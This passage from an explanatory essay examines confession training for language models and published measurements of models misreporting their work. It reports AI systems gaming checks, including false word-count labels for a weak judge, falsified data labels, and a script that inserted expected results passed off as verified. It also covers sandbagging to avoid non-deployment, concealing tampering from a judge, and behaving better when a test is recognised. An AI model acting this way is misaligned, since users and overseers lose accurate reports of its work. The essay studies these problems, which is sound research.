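Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize five reports, and the agent reads only three. The summary seems to cover all five, so the judge scoring it misses the gap and gives it 9 points out of 10. If the agent then confesses that it skipped two reports, it gets 10 points for the confession and keeps the 9 for the summary. If it claims it read all five and the confession judge catches this, it gets 0 for the confession but still keeps the 9. If a single score covered both the summary and the confession, admitting the gap might have cut that score from 9 to 5.

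In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this training to an anonymous tip line where offenders can collect a reward for turning themselves in and keep what they gained from the offense.

A model could try to trick the confession judge too. Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be easier, and explain why with a programming task. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving the task properly and a 50% chance of writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Cheating is then the better way to earn the answer's reward. But once the model has cheated, it can simply show how it did so, and a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than search the whole answer for faults. If $q$ is the chance that the judge accepts a true admission and $d$ is the chance that it accepts a false denial, honesty earns more when

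$$q>d$$

A judge that accepts half of all false denials would therefore still reward honesty more than lying, as long as it accepts more than half of true admissions.

OpenAI can train confessions on ordinary tasks as well as on specially built honesty tests, because the judge doesn't need advance information about whether the model followed its instructions. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used confession training 25% of the time.

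### What GPT-5 Thinking admitted

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction without admitting it in 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all responses, not of violations. If the model broke an instruction in half its responses, for example, it would have failed to admit about 9% of its violations.

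*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an independent summary of the research, adds that when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of the 12 tests. The summary also breaks down the results of five tests for hallucination, meaning invented facts:

| | Admitted a hallucination | Did not admit one |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

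By these figures, the model admitted 93% of its hallucinations. It also reported hallucinations in about a fifth of the answers that had none. The four shares add up to only 95.3%. If all the missing responses were unadmitted hallucinations, the model would have admitted 84% of its hallucinations.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the counts were right, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

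As training continued, the judge got worse at spotting wrong word counts in the answers, because the model had learned tricks like this. But the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures. This supports the idea that honesty can be the easier option even when the judge is easy to fool. However, a wrong word count is unusually easy to verify once someone has pointed it out. The researchers also did not repeat this experiment without the confession reward, so it is unclear how much that reward improved the confessions.

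### Mistakes the model has not noticed

OpenAI reports that almost all the missing confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had made a mistake without detecting it. A model can describe deliberate cheating and point to the evidence, but if it misunderstood the task, it won't detect anything to confess.

A confession would therefore be more likely to reveal skipped work than an honest mistake. When Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading them all, its tool calls contradicted the report, so a well-trained model should be able to admit that it skipped the rest. The agent in Yang and colleagues' study that failed to repair the missing database tables is a harder case, because a confession written before the user complained might well have listed the repair as complete. A user who receives a confession that reports no problems still has to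 check whether the work succeeded.

Confessions also currently reveal more about what a model did than why, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge. In one test, the prompt included a warning that the model would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, the model appeared to fully confess to underperforming on this test less often. In most of the cases they inspected where it did not fully confess, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit.

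Barak and colleagues also had another model try to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, it did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. This may be partly because the confession has a fixed format, so the confessing model can answer every question honestly and still leave out something it wasn't asked about.

### Will honesty stay the easiest option?

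Critics of the method mostly accept that it can work for blatant cheating, but doubt that it will work for subtle cheating. Suppose a model tampers with a measurement in a way that the judge would notice only 0.1% of the time. If the model explains what it did, the judge has a 5% chance of misunderstanding and marking the confession as inaccurate. An honest confession then passes 95% of the time ($q$), and one that omits the tampering passes 99.9% of the time ($d$). The model therefore does better by not mentioning the tampering and perhaps confessing to a few minor faults.

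The researchers reply that they are exploring ways to make the judge stronger, including letting it use more computation than the model, and that they penalize omissions heavily. A model that can't be sure what the judge will notice may also find it safer to confess. But a penalty has to be very large if the judge hardly ever notices. In the example, with a normal reward of 1 and nothing for a misunderstood admission, honesty pays only if the penalty $P$ satisfies

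$$0.95>0.999-0.001P$$

That requires a penalty more than 49 times the size of the normal reward.

It is also unclear whether the training made GPT-5 Thinking more honest or just more thorough. The model already confessed fairly well before this training, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions when they examined its failures from that stage, so there may have been little lying to correct. In a later training run, Barak and colleagues found that the confessions mainly changed from expressing uncertainty about the bad behavior to naming it as a failure.

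The researchers accept that greater thoroughness could explain much of the gain. They note, however, that the tests checked whether the confession mentioned one particular kind of misbehavior, which was not the question used in training, so the model had not simply learned what the training judge liked. More thorough confessions would still help someone checking an agent's work. But the tests gave the model no clear reason to lie in its confession, so they are weak evidence that it would stay honest if it had a reason to lie.

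A team at Anthropic ran a harder test, with models trained to lie about certain facts. The team tried several ways to get the models to always be honest in a separate output, but the models told the same lies there. None of these methods did better than training the models to be more honest in general.

### Who gets to read a confession?

OpenAI describes confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, during training and after release. The intended reader is the developer, or software the developer runs. In early 2026 the researchers wrote that the method needed more study before deployment, and by early December 2026 no product appears to have shown confessions to ordinary users.

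Users might not be able to request a confession either. People have tricked models into revealing restricted information by asking them to list what they were withholding, and a model trained to confess could be easier to trick this way. The researchers' answer is to train the model to confess only when the request comes in a system message, which the company or the business running the product controls.

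If a company did show confessions to users, it would have to keep users' reactions out of the training. A user who learns that an agent skipped two reports may give the work a bad rating. If that rating lowers the agent's reward, the agent could learn to confess less, as the model in Google's accidental training run learned to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

### What OpenAI publishes about false reports

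Developers publish some measurements of how often their models misreport their work, mostly in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and used another model to label the results. GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also replayed coding tasks from its own staff and rated misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behavior a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The card lists "overclaiming success" as an example of low-severity misbehavior, but some false reports are more serious. In one case flagged by the company's monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified. When someone challenged this, the model found that its script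 had simply inserted the expected result.

The card also describes tests with broken tools or impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often acknowledged that a tool was unavailable, and sometimes included a plan to disclose this, but its final answer could still present unverified work as finished. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed this. In Young's experiments with hints, the reasoning was usually more open than the final answer.

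OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has more direct tests of false reports. In one, the model needs to search the web but the search tool doesn't work, and OpenAI counts how often the final message fails to mention this. Another uses coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims about completed actions or checks. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims on those tasks four times as often as Astra.

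| OpenAI's measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Did not mention that the search tool was unavailable | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Staff coding tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Staff coding tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The improvement on the search test is almost fiftyfold based on the figures in the table, but tenfold according to the main part of the card, which apparently used an earlier version. When OpenAI ran the test with time limits like those it uses for dots, its always-on agents, Astra's failure rate was between 2.5% and 3.3%.

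The severity figures cover every kind of misbehavior, such as using passwords without permission, so they aren't rates of false reports. OpenAI also based these flags on the models' chains of thought. It warns in the same card that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's, so flags may have dropped partly because misbehavior became harder to see. The search and coding tests don't have this problem because they examine the final message. Sediqin and colleagues independently found that GPT-6.1 Sol made fewer false claims than GPT-5.6 Sol, which also suggests that the newer models really are better.

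Astra did not always correct itself when questioned, though. In a simulated research task from the evaluation company Apollo Research, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or did not correct them.

### Anthropic's figures, and models that recognize a test

According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed to have done a full review in 39 of 100 runs. The two tests differ, and a model that summarizes its code honestly may still misreport a long review.

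Progress has not been steady across releases. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". The model more often followed system prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false. This matters to people who use chatbots run by other businesses, because those businesses write the system prompts.

All these tests are less informative if models behave better when they recognize a test. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples, depending on reasoning effort, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI's replayed coding tasks looked more natural, and Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in only 9.6% of them. Excluding the tasks where either model showed awareness did not shrink Astra's advantage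 in severe flags.

Telling a model that it is being tested can make it much less likely to take a shortcut. In an informal experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by disclosing that the task was part of a test of agent behavior. The same disclosure lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

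The experiment also uncovered false reports. At first, Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that the automatic graders appeared to be wrong when they flagged it for cheating. On closer inspection, the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences materially changed what the solutions did. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the false descriptions did initially mislead a researcher who was looking for cheating.

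In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that estimate, outsiders can't tell how much to adjust a published rate of dishonesty to predict what users will encounter.
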